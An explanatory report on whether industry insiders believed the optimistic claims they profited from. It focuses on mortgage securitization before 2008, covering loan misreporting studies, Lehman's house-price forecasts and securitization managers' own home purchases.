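# Do insiders believe the optimism they profit from? Evidence from housing finance, tobacco, oil and AI developers

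## What it means for an insider to believe a profitable claim

An insider, in this report, is someone who through their job knows more than the public about a product or asset and gains when others think well of it. People who make or sell a product usually fit this definition. The gain may be money, status or freedom from regulation. Profitable optimism is a favourable claim about value or safety that earns an insider such a gain. Banks, cigarette makers, oil companies and, lately, AI developers have all made claims of this kind, and outsiders have had to guess whether the people making them believed them.

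Insiders in two industries appear to have differed in whether they believed the claims they profited from. Cheng, Raina and Xiong found in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) that midlevel managers who packaged American mortgages for investors increased their own exposure to housing in the years before the 2008 crash. American cigarette companies denied for decades that anyone had proved smoking harmful, while many of their own scientists privately accepted that it was. The two industries expressed much the same confidence in public, so their statements alone would not have revealed this difference.

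The managers worked in securitization, which begins with pooling assets of a certain type (Jobst 2008, *What Is Securitization?*). A lender that has made thousands of home loans sells them to a separate company, which raises the money by selling bonds, and the homeowners' monthly payments go to the bondholders. Business Law Today's *What Is a Securitization?* says the sale must be genuine so that the lender's creditors can't reach the loans if the lender goes bankrupt. The issuer may also divide the bonds into tranches, which carry different amounts of risk. Firms that create and sell such bonds are the sell side, and firms that invest in them are the buy side. A lender that passes its loans on has less reason to check whether the borrower can pay. Firms throughout the chain earn fees as long as buyers expect house prices to hold up, so believing that they would was very profitable.

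### Four states of mind behind one sentence

The belief that matters is the insider's private one, which is what he would bet on if nobody were watching and he gained nothing by persuading anyone. Suppose a used-car dealer tells a customer that a car's gearbox is sound. He could be in any of four states of mind when he says this.

A car dealer who says a gearbox is sound may sincerely believe it. If a mechanic opened the gearbox and found nothing wrong, and the dealer would say the same about a car he didn't want to sell, then his belief is probably sincere, though he may still be mistaken.

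A car seller may hold a motivated belief. On the test drive he heard a faint whine and put it down to the tyres. He sincerely believes that, but the same whine would have worried him if he had been buying the car. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats such beliefs as the result of a tradeoff, usually implicit, between accuracy and desirability.

He may be wilfully blind, meaning that he suspects the gearbox is faulty and cancels the inspection to avoid finding out. The US Supreme Court defined this state in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had bought a rival's fryer abroad, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without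 telling him about the copying. He missed the rival's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of those he had found. The Court held that a jury could treat this as knowledge. The standard is higher than recklessness, where a person only knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and higher still than negligence, where he should have known of the risk but did not.

A man who says the car he is selling is sound may be lying if his mechanic has told him that the gearbox will fail by winter. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement one believes to be false to another person, with the intention that the other person believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a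 cemetery, though he believes the comrade is somewhere else. The prisoner has lied by this definition, even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

The traditional definition of lying does not cover every dealer who misleads a buyer. A dealer who replies "it passed its inspection in March", knowing that the whine began in April, has not lied, because his statement is true. This report still groups him with the liars, because he would bet against the gearbox. The dealer who cancelled the inspection is harder to classify. He does not quite believe his statement is false, so he is not lying under the traditional definition. He would be lying under a looser definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, which requires only that the speaker does not believe what he states.

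An outsider cannot look into the dealer's head, but each pair of states predicts some difference in what he does.

| Pair | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Sincere belief and lying | What he does at his own expense. A believer will give the car to his daughter or pay for the warranty himself; a liar finds reasons not to. |
| Motivated belief and lying | The same choice, together with what he writes to his business partner about the car. |
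| Wilful blindness and lying | Whether the bad news ever reached him. A liar has the mechanic's report; a wilfully blind dealer has a cancelled appointment. |
| Sincere belief and wilful blindness | His answer when someone offers a free inspection. |
| Motivated belief and wilful blindness | Signs of suspicion beforehand, such as a hedge in the contract or careful instructions about what the mechanic should leave alone. |
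| Sincere belief and motivated belief | Whether he judges the same whine differently when he is the buyer. |

The line between motivated belief and wilful blindness is the hardest to draw in practice. Bénabou and Tirole count avoiding information among the ordinary methods of self-deception, along with failing to take in bad news that has already arrived. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, separates these by timing, with wilful blindness coming before the news and denial after it. The legal definition also requires that the person already believed the unwelcome fact was probably true, which is what an investigator has to establish. A manager who never asked because the question never occurred to him is not wilfully blind, however convenient his ignorance was.

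### Whether they believed it, and whether the reward was the cause

"Did they believe it?" combines two questions, whether the insiders privately held the claim and whether the reward caused them to hold it. If a car dealer vouches for a hatchback and then gives it to his daughter, that largely answers the first question but not the second, because a dealer who has talked himself into trusting the gearbox would give her the car as readily as one who has a clean inspection report.

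Field studies of insiders mostly answer the first question. Cheng and colleagues state that their tests do not distinguish between possible reasons why the managers were unaware of the bubble. They note that bad incentives could themselves have distorted the managers' beliefs, and that evidence of unawareness would fit that explanation.

An experiment can examine both, because the experimenter assigns the interests. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 112 people the same information about a company and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each agent wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure from a panel of professors, which was $14 million. If the agents had only been slanting their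 advice to help their clients, the two sides' private valuations should have been similar. Instead, sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

So the agents apparently believed their slanted figures, and their role had caused the slant. Some agents earned a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with further business, but these differences had no significant effect on their private valuations. Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to a partisan influenced the agents more than pay did. That may be right, but the experiment had 56 agents spread over six conditions and the sums were a few dollars, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of very large bonuses.

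### Why the answer changes the remedy

Under United States law, a company's liability for a mistaken opinion can depend on whether it sincerely held that opinion. The pharmacy company Omnicare told investors in 2005 that it believed its contracts with drug suppliers were lawful, and the federal government later alleged that the company had taken kickbacks. When investors sued, the Supreme Court held that a sincere statement of pure opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if the belief proves wrong, as the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. Investors may still sue over omissions, according to ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits*, because a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker formed it. A company that sincerely believes its contracts are lawful can therefore mislead investors by omitting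 that it has little basis for the belief.

Penalties work well against liars, because a liar knows which of his statements is false and can stop making it when the fine is large enough. A rule that requires him to open his files also exposes the gap between what he knew and what he said. Penalties can work against wilful blindness too, once courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge, since staying ignorant then gives no protection. So can compulsory testing, which removes the option of not finding out.

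Someone who believes his own claim does not think the penalty for false statements applies to him. Nor can he simply correct for his bias when he is paid to do so. In the valuation experiment, buyers' agents estimated that their role had lowered their private valuations by about $0.13 million, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'. Experience gives limited protection against this bias. Moore and colleagues also gave hard accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four firms. Those who imagined that the company under audit had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The auditors were almost certainly on guard against bias, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and had signed a consent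 form with the words "Auditor independence and bias" in the title.

Making an adviser announce a conflict of interest is a much weaker remedy than making a company publish its internal test results, which outsiders can check. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued, according to a summary by the accountant James Martin, that investors cannot properly factor such an announcement into their decisions and that making it could increase the auditor's bias. Almendron's opinion piece *Stumbling into bad behavior* cites a 2005 study by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore in which disclosure made people feel absolved of their duty to be objective and made those they advised more trusting.

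Believers might benefit from the judgement of someone who does not share their position, such as an auditor whom the client cannot dismiss. Better information can also help if people inside the organisation are free to bring it. Bénabou argues that organisations should commit in advance to protecting whistle-blowers and devil's advocates, because once bad news arrives everyone may prefer to silence whoever brings it. A common proposal after 2008 was to pay bankers in shares that they could not quickly sell, so that they would suffer along with their firms. But a manager who thinks housing is safe will accept those shares and carry on as before, and Cheng and colleagues warn that changes to pay contracts may not be enough by themselves. They suggest securities that would reward people for finding out about rare disasters.

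Regulators who misjudge whether insiders believe their own claims will respond in the wrong way. If they assume that sincere insiders are lying, they will search for an incriminating memo, fail to find one, and perhaps conclude that the industry is sound. If they mistake lying for sincere belief, they will try to correct insiders with information the insiders already have.

### What counts as evidence, and how much

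Four kinds of evidence bear on private belief. The one most people think of first is personal stakes, meaning the money, health or career that an insider has exposed to the risk. Economists call a belief inferred from such choices a revealed belief, because the person loses something if the belief is wrong. The inference is always uncertain because people can have other reasons for their choices. People also buy houses to live in, and a trader may buy an asset he thinks is overpriced in the hope of selling before the price falls, which is known as riding the bubble. Investigators therefore want a control group of comparable people without the insider's information or incentives, to show how people ordinarily behaved at the time.

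Private documents can be blunter. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* draws on internal papers in which company lawyers steered scientists away from particular lines of research, which is hard to reconcile with the company's claim that it did not believe smoking kills. But documents often become public through lawsuits, in which one side has searched for the most damaging ones, and a chemist's memo does not establish what the chairman thought. Internal forecasts have an advantage, because a firm that plans its own spending around a forecast has good reason to want it to be accurate. Experiments can show that a role causes a belief, though in a laboratory and with small stakes.

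To weigh any of this, ask how much more probable the evidence would be if the insider were sincere than if he were not. That ratio is the likelihood ratio, and it enters a simple rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence if sincere) / P(evidence if not)

The prior odds are the odds that an insider is sincere before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after considering it. "Sincere" has to include motivated belief here, because motivated believers also privately hold the claim.

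Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a manager believes housing is safe, then learns that he bought a second home during the boom. If 12 in 100 managers who believe in housing would do this in a given year, and 4 in 100 of those who doubt it, the purchase is three times as likely from a believer. The odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Now suppose that many doubters buy in the hope of selling before prices fall, so that 9 in 100 of them make such a purchase. The ratio falls to about 1.3 and the probability to 57 per cent. If the manager bought nothing, the original figures give a ratio of 88/96, or about 0.92, which barely changes the odds, because most people do not buy a second home in any given year, whatever they think of the market.

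Public praise for the product is even weaker evidence of belief. Believers and liars offer it at nearly the same rate, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1, however passionate the speech. Several pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying their ratios, but only if each adds something independent of the others. If one large bonus paid for both a beach house and a bigger family home, counting the two purchases separately would exaggerate the case for sincerity.

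## State which claim is in question and who held it

"Did Wall Street know?" has no single answer, because people on Wall Street made several claims about mortgages. Two matter most, and a banker could believe one while doubting the other. The price claim was that house prices would keep rising across the United States. The loan claim was that the mortgages inside a bond matched their description in the documents investors received.

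Economists' accounts of the crash also tend to concentrate on one claim or the other. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) describes an "inside job" account. In this account, a broker talks a borrower into a loan that will soon become unaffordable. An investment bank hides the loan inside a complicated bond and sells the bond to an investor who cannot see the problem. The broker and the banker know the loan will probably fail, but they have collected their fees and someone else will bear the loss.

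Foote and colleagues argue instead that borrowers, bankers and investors all mistakenly expected house prices to keep rising. If prices rise, a lender loses little when a borrower defaults, because the house is worth more than the debt. That expectation would make lending to people with poor credit histories look sensible to everyone involved, without any deception.

### What Lehman's analysts thought about house prices

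In August 2005 two analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu, published a forecast for a pool of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit. They estimated the probability of five possible paths for house prices and how much of the pool's value investors would lose under each. Foote and colleagues reproduce their figures, and the last column below shows each loss multiplied by its probability.

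| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Predicted loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 1.4% | 0.21 |
| (unnamed) | Up 8% a year for the life of the pool | 15% | 3.2% | 0.48 |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% | 2.80 |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% | 1.67 |
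| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% | 0.86 |

The contributions add up to an expected loss of about 6.0 per cent. Now suppose a reader accepted every loss estimate but thought a meltdown was as likely as not. If he raises its probability to 50 per cent and shrinks the other four in proportion, those four have an average loss of 5.43 per cent between them, and the expected loss becomes

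0.5 × 5.43 + 0.5 × 17.1 = 11.3 per cent.

That is nearly double the original figure. The pessimistic reader disagrees with the analysts only about where house prices are going, and he knows nothing about borrowers that they didn't.

The disagreement matters even more to someone who owns a single tranche of the bonds, because the lower tranches absorb losses first. The analysts wrote that the pessimistic scenario would wipe out the lowest-rated tranches and that a meltdown would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated ones. For an investor in a middle tranche that could survive anything except a meltdown, the chance of disaster rises from one in twenty to one in two.

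The loss estimates turned out to be good. House prices later fell about 10 per cent a year, twice as fast as in the meltdown scenario, as Willen pointed out in the Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013). By 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22 per cent on a group of bonds that held mostly loans from the second half of 2005. Mago and Shu also can't have thought subprime borrowers were reliable. If a lender recovers half the debt on each failed loan, a 17.1 per cent loss means about a third of the borrowers lose their homes.

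Mago and Shu's probabilities were much worse. They gave an 80 per cent chance to the three scenarios in which house prices kept rising by at least 5 per cent a year. The economist Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1 per cent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004.

So the analysts understood the danger and, at least in print, gave it a low probability. It is less certain whether they privately believed that figure. Lehman sold mortgage bonds, so an analyst who wanted to help the sales desk had a reason to write 5 per cent rather than 25. But a firm that wanted to hide the danger would probably have left out the bottom row, since any client could assign it his own probability.

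Analysts at JPMorgan stayed optimistic even after house prices had begun to fall. They reported "early stabilization signs" in December 2006, and in September 2007 they titled a report "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation). Six weeks later, they gave a report a title that began with "UGLY!" The market seems to have kept surprising them, though JPMorgan was also on the sell side.

The banks' own losses are better evidence for the mistaken-beliefs account. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on subprime mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Six of the ten biggest losers had packaged subprime loans into bonds and owned companies that made such loans. The biggest winner, John Paulson, was a hedge fund manager who had never traded mortgages before. He made $15 billion by betting against them.

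Paulson and his colleague Paolo Pellegrini relied on a chart of past house prices. Prices had risen by 1.4 per cent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000 and by more than 7 per cent a year over the next five years, so they would have to fall by almost 40 per cent to return to their old trend. Anyone could have drawn that chart, so working in mortgages gave a banker little or perhaps no advantage over the public in judging the price claim.

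### What banks knew about the loans

The banks had a large information advantage on the loan claim. Griffin (2021) argues in *Ten Years of Evidence* that underwriters, the banks that assembled and sold the bonds, knowingly misreported important facts about the loans. He draws on loan records, the banks' own checks and what banks admitted in settlements with the government.

Researchers can detect misreporting in loan records by comparing them with a second source. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2013), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, matched the data that investors received with a credit bureau's files on the same borrowers. More than 6 per cent of the loans that sellers described as financing the borrower's own home had gone to people who lived elsewhere. More than 7 per cent of the loans reported as having no second mortgage on the same property did have one.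 About one loan in ten had at least one of these faults, and such loans were over 60 per cent more likely to fall into serious arrears than similar loans without them.

Griffin and Maturana (2016), in *Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?*, added a third kind of misreporting, the overstated appraisal, which values a house at more than it is worth. They detected it by comparing appraisals with estimates from a computer model. Adding overstated appraisals to the other two kinds raised the share of loans with some misreporting to 48.8 per cent.

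Most of that increase comes from the appraisals. In Griffin's summary, about 10 per cent of loans had a hidden second mortgage and about 7 per cent had a false statement about who would live in the house. Even if no loan had both faults, the two together would account for only 17 per cent of loans. The remaining 32 per cent or so must count as misreported because of the appraisal alone.

The 48.8 per cent figure therefore depends on how well anyone can measure an overstated appraisal. Demiroglu and James argue in *Indicators of Collateral Misreporting* (2018) that appraisals could look inflated even if appraisers were unbiased, because computer models make large errors and lenders turn down loans when the appraisal comes in low, which leaves a disproportionate share of high appraisals among approved loans. Kruger and Maturana (2021), in *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed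 security market*, found that 45 per cent of appraisals for house purchases exactly equalled the purchase price and that almost none fell below it. Honest errors would not match the price so often, so appraisers were evidently aiming at it. As Griffin accepts, however, an appraiser who aims at the price has not necessarily overstated the value.

One in ten is therefore the safer figure to quote. The true share is probably higher, since neither study counts borrowers who exaggerated their income.

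A false entry in a loan file also doesn't prove that the bank lied. *The Concept and Federal Crime of Mortgage Fraud* (2020) separates fraud in getting a mortgage from fraud in selling mortgage bonds, and warns that not every misstatement in an application is fraud. A borrower may tell the lender that he will live in a house he plans to rent out. If the lender believes him and passes the statement on to investors, it is sincerely repeating a false statement.

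Piskorski and colleagues could partly trace who was responsible, because they had the internal records of one large subprime lender. False statements about who would live in the house entered the records early, possibly through the borrower or a broker. But the lender's files listed second mortgages that investors never heard about. Griffin and Maturana found that in two-thirds of cases the company that made the first loan also made the hidden second one. Such a company could hardly have been unaware of the second loan, though the employee who prepared the data for investors might have been.

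The strongest evidence about the underwriters comes from due diligence, the checks a bank makes before buying a pool of loans. Underwriters paid outside firms to examine samples of loans. When these firms reported that some loans failed the lender's own standards, the banks often waived the objection and put the loans into bonds anyway. They also failed to apply the sample's findings to the rest of the pool. According to Griffin, eleven banks acknowledged such practices in settlements with the US government and confirmed that the problems were widely known inside their companies.

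The Justice Department announced in 2014 that Citigroup had agreed, in a statement of facts, that it sold bonds containing loans it "knew had material defects". One of its traders had read the due diligence reports and written in an email that "we should start praying". Fortune (2014) pointed out that the settlement quoted only a few sentences from this one email, which the trader had sent early in the preparation of a single deal. The email is good evidence of what that trader feared that day, but weak evidence of what anyone else at Citigroup thought.

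The admissions in the settlements are more informative than the amounts. Griffin counts at least $137 billion in public settlements over mortgage bonds, but a bank may pay to end a case it could have won. The admissions are limited evidence too, because the bank's lawyers negotiate their wording and a company's admission does not show which employees knew.

Griffin has a financial interest in this subject. He disclosed in the 2020 manuscript of his article that he owns a consulting firm that has worked for the Justice Department and other clients on mortgage fraud and related matters, and another company that is a party to lawsuits against banks. Foote, Gerardi and Willen worked at regional Federal Reserve banks, and the Federal Reserve supervised many of the lenders, so they may have had some reason to prefer an account in which nobody saw the crash coming. Both accounts warrant the same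 caution as a banker's. But much of Griffin's evidence doesn't depend on his word, because other economists collected some of the loan data and the banks signed the statements of facts.

### Whether investors were fooled

Foote and colleagues reply that investors were well informed and knew when they were buying loans with unverified incomes. A prospectus, the document that describes a bond to buyers, gave detailed breakdowns of borrowers' credit scores and of how much they had borrowed against their homes. A four-letter code showed whether anyone had checked a borrower's finances. SIVA, for example, meant that the borrower had stated his income without verification but that the lender had verified his assets. Investors also received monthly records on every loan and used standard software to work out how each tranche would perform.

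Investors never saw the due diligence reports, and a code for unverified income doesn't show that the lender left out a second mortgage. Piskorski and colleagues also found no evidence that bonds with more misreported loans paid higher returns. If investors had known which bonds were worse, they should have demanded a higher return on them.

Willen, with help from Foote and Gerardi, gave two reasons why the misreporting might not have misled investors about the overall risk. Buyers who can't check a seller's statements assume some are false, as used-car buyers do. Investors also predicted defaults from the record of earlier loans with the same labels, and some of those labels had been false too.

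These findings are compatible because Piskorski and colleagues compared bonds with one another, which would not detect a discount that investors applied equally to all of them. Investors may have allowed for a normal amount of false information without knowing which bonds contained the most.

Willen also calculated how far misreporting could have misled an investor who believed every label. He took the highest estimate from Piskorski and colleagues, in which 15 per cent of loans had some misreporting and those loans were 1.6 times as likely to default. Actual defaults would then exceed the forecast by a factor of

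0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 1.6 = 1.09.

An investor who expected 8 per cent of loans to default would see 8.72 per cent default. Actual defaults on subprime loans from 2006 were about 40 percentage points above expectations.

The conclusion holds even with Griffin and Maturana's much higher estimate of misreporting. They found that misreported loans were 51 per cent more likely to fall behind. With 48.8 per cent of loans misreported, the forecast is multiplied by 0.512 + 0.488 × 1.51, or about 1.25, which raises it from 8 per cent to 10 per cent. That increase accounts for only 2 of the 40 points.

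This calculation takes the fall in house prices as given, but Griffin argues that dishonest lending helped cause it. In postal districts where the worst lenders had a large market share, prices rose by 60.9 per cent from 2003 to 2006 and then fell by 32.5 per cent. Where those lenders had a small share, prices rose by 25.9 per cent and fell by 5.4 per cent. He acknowledges that this does not prove the lending caused the price changes.

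More than a decade after the crisis, economists still disagreed about whether fraud was its root cause, according to the American Economic Association's *Fraud and the financial crisis* (2022). But we can judge sincerity without settling that question. A bank that hides a second mortgage it knows about has deceived the buyer even if the loss is small. Foote and colleagues make a good case that deception about the loans did not cause most of the losses, but that does not show the sellers were honest.

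### How one person can be sincere about prices and deceptive about loans

Suppose a trader is preparing a mortgage bond for sale in the spring of 2006. One of the loans is for $180,000 on a house worth $200,000, and the sale documents describe the borrower as owing 90 per cent of the house's value. The trader has read a report showing that the borrower also has a second mortgage of $20,000, so he owes 100 per cent, but she leaves the description as it is.

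She also expects house prices to rise by 8 per cent a year. If she is right, the house will be worth about $233,000 in two years, more than the $200,000 debt. She considers the false description a technicality that will never hurt anyone. If prices instead fall by 10 per cent a year, the house will be worth $162,000, which is $38,000 less than the debt.

This trader would privately bet on her claim about prices, so she is sincere about it. She is lying about the loan, though, because she would bet against what its documents state. Her optimism about prices makes the lie easier, because it leads her to think the lie is harmless.

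Griffin doubts that many such people existed, because he thinks it unlikely that bankers could see so many poor loans and mounting defaults and still be optimistic about housing. His argument is strong for someone reading default reports in early 2007, but weaker for 2005, when the loans were mostly still performing. Foote and colleagues report that even among borrowers with low credit scores who took out loans before 2006, more than 80 per cent had avoided serious arrears two years later.

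Evidence about one claim should not be used to settle the other. If the trader bought a house for herself that spring, as some of the managers Cheng and colleagues studied did, the purchase would be evidence of what she thought about house prices, but hardly any evidence of whether she had described the loans honestly. An email about praying over a due diligence report would mainly be evidence about the loans.

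Conversely, a salesman might describe every loan accurately, including those with unverified incomes, but tell clients that house prices will rise when he privately expects them to fall.

### Why "the bank knew" is too vague

Two groups in the same firm can hold contradictory beliefs. At the height of the boom, mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out certain lower-rated tranches of subprime bonds. Meanwhile, UBS was buying and selling collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds made by pooling tranches of other bonds. Many of these CDOs contained exactly the tranches the analysts had warned about and would become nearly worthless if house prices fell.

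Foote and colleagues explain how the two groups could have reached such different views. The mortgage analysts modelled individual borrowers and could work out what would happen if house prices fell everywhere. CDO analysts on Wall Street used past market data, which did not include a nationwide fall in prices, so the lower-rated tranches had rarely failed together. Foote and colleagues suggest that people who saw the danger may have had no incentive to speak up, or that nobody listened to them. If so, the important failure was that information did not pass between groups within the same firm.

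Commercial pressure may have kept some of these errors in place. Griffin describes a settlement in which the rating agency S&P acknowledged delaying a tougher CDO model because it feared losing business. The analysts who built the tougher model and the executives who delayed it presumably had different beliefs about the old one.

It is even harder to say what top bankers believed. Griffin, who makes the fullest case for fraud, writes that academics have not agreed on whether they foresaw the crash. He does not accept that the banks' losses prove their leaders were optimistic. Several banks had bet against lower-rated mortgage bonds while holding the highest-rated ones, which they planned to sell once the bets paid off. He thinks they probably believed they were protected and did not expect the market to collapse so quickly. An executive in that position would have been pessimistic about subprime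 mortgages but wrong about the danger to his own bank.

### Writing the question down

An investigator can avoid most of these confusions by writing down four things before looking at any evidence of belief.

1. The claim, as a sentence that could turn out to be false. "Housing is safe" is too vague to test. "Average American house prices will not fall in the next three years" is specific enough.
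2. The person, or the smallest group whose knowledge the investigator can trace. A trading desk is better than a bank, and a bank is better than "Wall Street".
3. The date on which the person made the claim. Nothing that came to light afterwards counts against him.
4. What the person could have known by then. This should separate what he had actually read, what he could have obtained by asking, and what anyone could have looked up.

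Here is how some of the cases above would look.

| Claim | Person | Date | What they could have known |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices will probably keep rising by at least 5% a year | The two Lehman analysts | August 2005 | The public history of house prices, and their own estimate of losses if prices fell |
| This property has no second mortgage | The manager responsible for the data at a lender that made both loans | When the lender sold the loan | The company's own loan files |
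| The loans in this bond meet the stated standards | The Citigroup trader | Early in the deal | The due diligence reports, which he had read |
| Lower-rated tranches will rarely fail together | A CDO analyst at UBS | The height of the boom | Past market data, and reports that colleagues had already published |

The investigator should then assign each piece of evidence to the row it bears on. If a row has no evidence of its own, we still don't know whether that person believed that claim, however much evidence there is about his colleagues.

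## Examine insiders' own purchases: securitization managers and their homes

A person who expects house prices to crash has good reason not to buy another house, so Cheng and colleagues used securitization managers' own home purchases to test what the managers believed. The managers' jobs rewarded optimism about housing, but nobody paid them to be optimistic when they bought their own homes, and a mistake could cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Their purchases are evidence of what they believed about house prices, not about the loans.

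If the managers knew that a large housing crash was likely and close, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, before prices fell. Selling a family home is expensive and nobody can time a crash exactly, so they might instead have avoided buying more. Either way, their housing investments should have done better than other people's. Any homes they did buy should also have been cheap relative to their current incomes, because a crash would end their bonuses.

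Testing all four predictions requires a control group. Most Americans kept their homes in 2005, so a manager who kept his was not unusual.

### The people and the records

Cheng and colleagues took their managers from the registration list of the American Securitization Forum's conference, the industry's largest, which met in Las Vegas in early 2006. About 1,760 people had registered. The researchers drew 613 names, deliberately taking extra from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and the mortgage lender Countrywide, and kept 400. They dropped 94 people who worked on other kinds of debt, such as credit cards, and 13 who were not midlevel. Most of the others they dropped lived abroad or had names too common to trace. Of the 400 managers, 239 worked on the buy side and 161 on the sell side.

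The researchers chose midlevel managers over chief executives because midlevel managers priced and traded mortgage bonds. These managers were probably the people on Wall Street best placed to see trouble coming in the loan data.

The first control group, for comparison with other people in finance, was 400 equity analysts, who assess companies' shares for investors. They covered large American companies other than homebuilders. Like the managers, they earned more during the boom, and they worked for similar firms, but they learned little about mortgages from their work. The second group, for comparison with well-off people outside finance, was 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law. Cheng and colleagues matched each lawyer to a manager by place of work and by age, to within five years.

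The housing histories came from LexisNexis, a commercial database of deeds, property tax assessments and other public records. For each person, the researchers also looked for homes owned by a trust in his name or by someone who had co-owned another property with him, such as his wife. The database also covers people who have never owned a home, which matters because caution means not buying, and a list of buyers alone would not show that.

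### How often the managers bought and sold

The researchers measured each kind of transaction by its intensity:

intensity in year t = number of transactions of that kind in year t / number of people who could have made one

They concentrated on second homes and moves to more expensive homes, because people often buy a first home when they marry or have children, whatever they think of the market. Only homeowners can make either of these purchases, so the rates are per homeowner. In 2005, the 290 homeowners among the managers made about 35 such purchases, a rate of 0.121 (35/290). The 270 homeowners among the analysts made about 19, a rate of 0.070.

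The table gives the intensities for each group. "Sold" means that the person sold a home without replacing it within six months.

| Year | Managers bought | Analysts bought | Lawyers bought | Managers sold | Analysts sold | Lawyers sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 0.097 | 0.081 | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| 2005 | 0.121 | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| 2006 | 0.073 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
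| 2007 | 0.087 | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 2008 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.038 | 0.030 |

The managers bought more than either control group in every year from 2004 to 2007. The 2005 gap between managers and analysts amounts to only about 15 purchases. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, because chance would produce a gap at least that big slightly more than 5 per cent of the time if the two groups really bought at the same rate. The gap widens to 0.068 and easily passes the threshold once the researchers adjust for age and for whether people already owned several homes. More analysts than managers already owned several homes, and such owners bought more often.

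The comparison with the lawyers is weaker. After the same adjustments, the managers' extra purchases were not statistically significant in 2004, 2005 or 2006. When Cheng and colleagues combined 2004 and 2005 in a supplement to the article, the managers did buy significantly more than the lawyers, at 0.109 against 0.068. Most of the other differences during the boom could easily be due to chance.

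The managers also bought at a higher rate in 2002 (0.113) than analysts (0.075) or lawyers (0.072). House prices still had years to rise, so few people would call those purchases a mistake. The managers may therefore have been keen to buy property for reasons that had little to do with the later bubble.

The managers' home purchases fell sharply between 2005 and 2006, which might suggest that they were starting to worry. But their purchase rate rose again in 2007, when prices had begun to fall, and was higher than either control group's.

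The managers also did not sell early. They sold less often than the analysts in each of the three boom years, although the numbers are tiny (about seven sales in 2005, compared with the analysts' twelve) and the differences are not significant. They did not begin to sell more than the others until 2007.

The evidence that the managers were no more cautious than other people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they were more optimistic. The first point alone counts against the idea that they knew a crash was coming.

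### Whether their trading paid off

A manager who bought eagerly in 2003 and sold in 2006 might have been timing the market, but his purchases alone would make him look like a believer. Cheng and colleagues therefore calculated how much each person gained or lost by trading homes after the start of 2000.

The researchers compared each person's return with what he would have earned by keeping his original homes and never trading. Suppose a manager starts with a house worth $400,000 and $600,000 in cash, and ignore interest. If he does nothing and the house is worth $600,000 in 2010, he ends with $1.2 million, a gain of 20 per cent. If he instead spends all the cash on a second home in 2005, and that home is worth $500,000 in 2010, he ends with $1.1 million, a gain of 10 per cent, so trading has lowered his return by 10 percentage points.

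All three groups would have done better by never trading. On average, trading lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points and the analysts' and lawyers' by 2.0 points each. After adjusting for age, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts, which is statistically significant, and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, which is not. In total returns from the end of 2006 to the end of 2010, however, the lawyers lost slightly more than the managers, at 8.1 per cent compared with 7.4.

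These figures look small for a housing crash because the calculation assumes that each person started with enough cash to buy all their later homes without a mortgage. Most of this wealth was therefore safe from falling house prices at first. Halving the assumed starting cash doubles the gap between managers and analysts to 5.5 points.

The researchers also looked for signs of knowledge among the managers the public most suspected of having it. Sell-side managers' trading did 6.0 points worse than that of buy-side managers, even though sell-side managers created the bonds and might have been expected to get out first. Managers at the firms whose shares fell most in the crisis did 6.7 points worse than those at the firms whose shares held up best.

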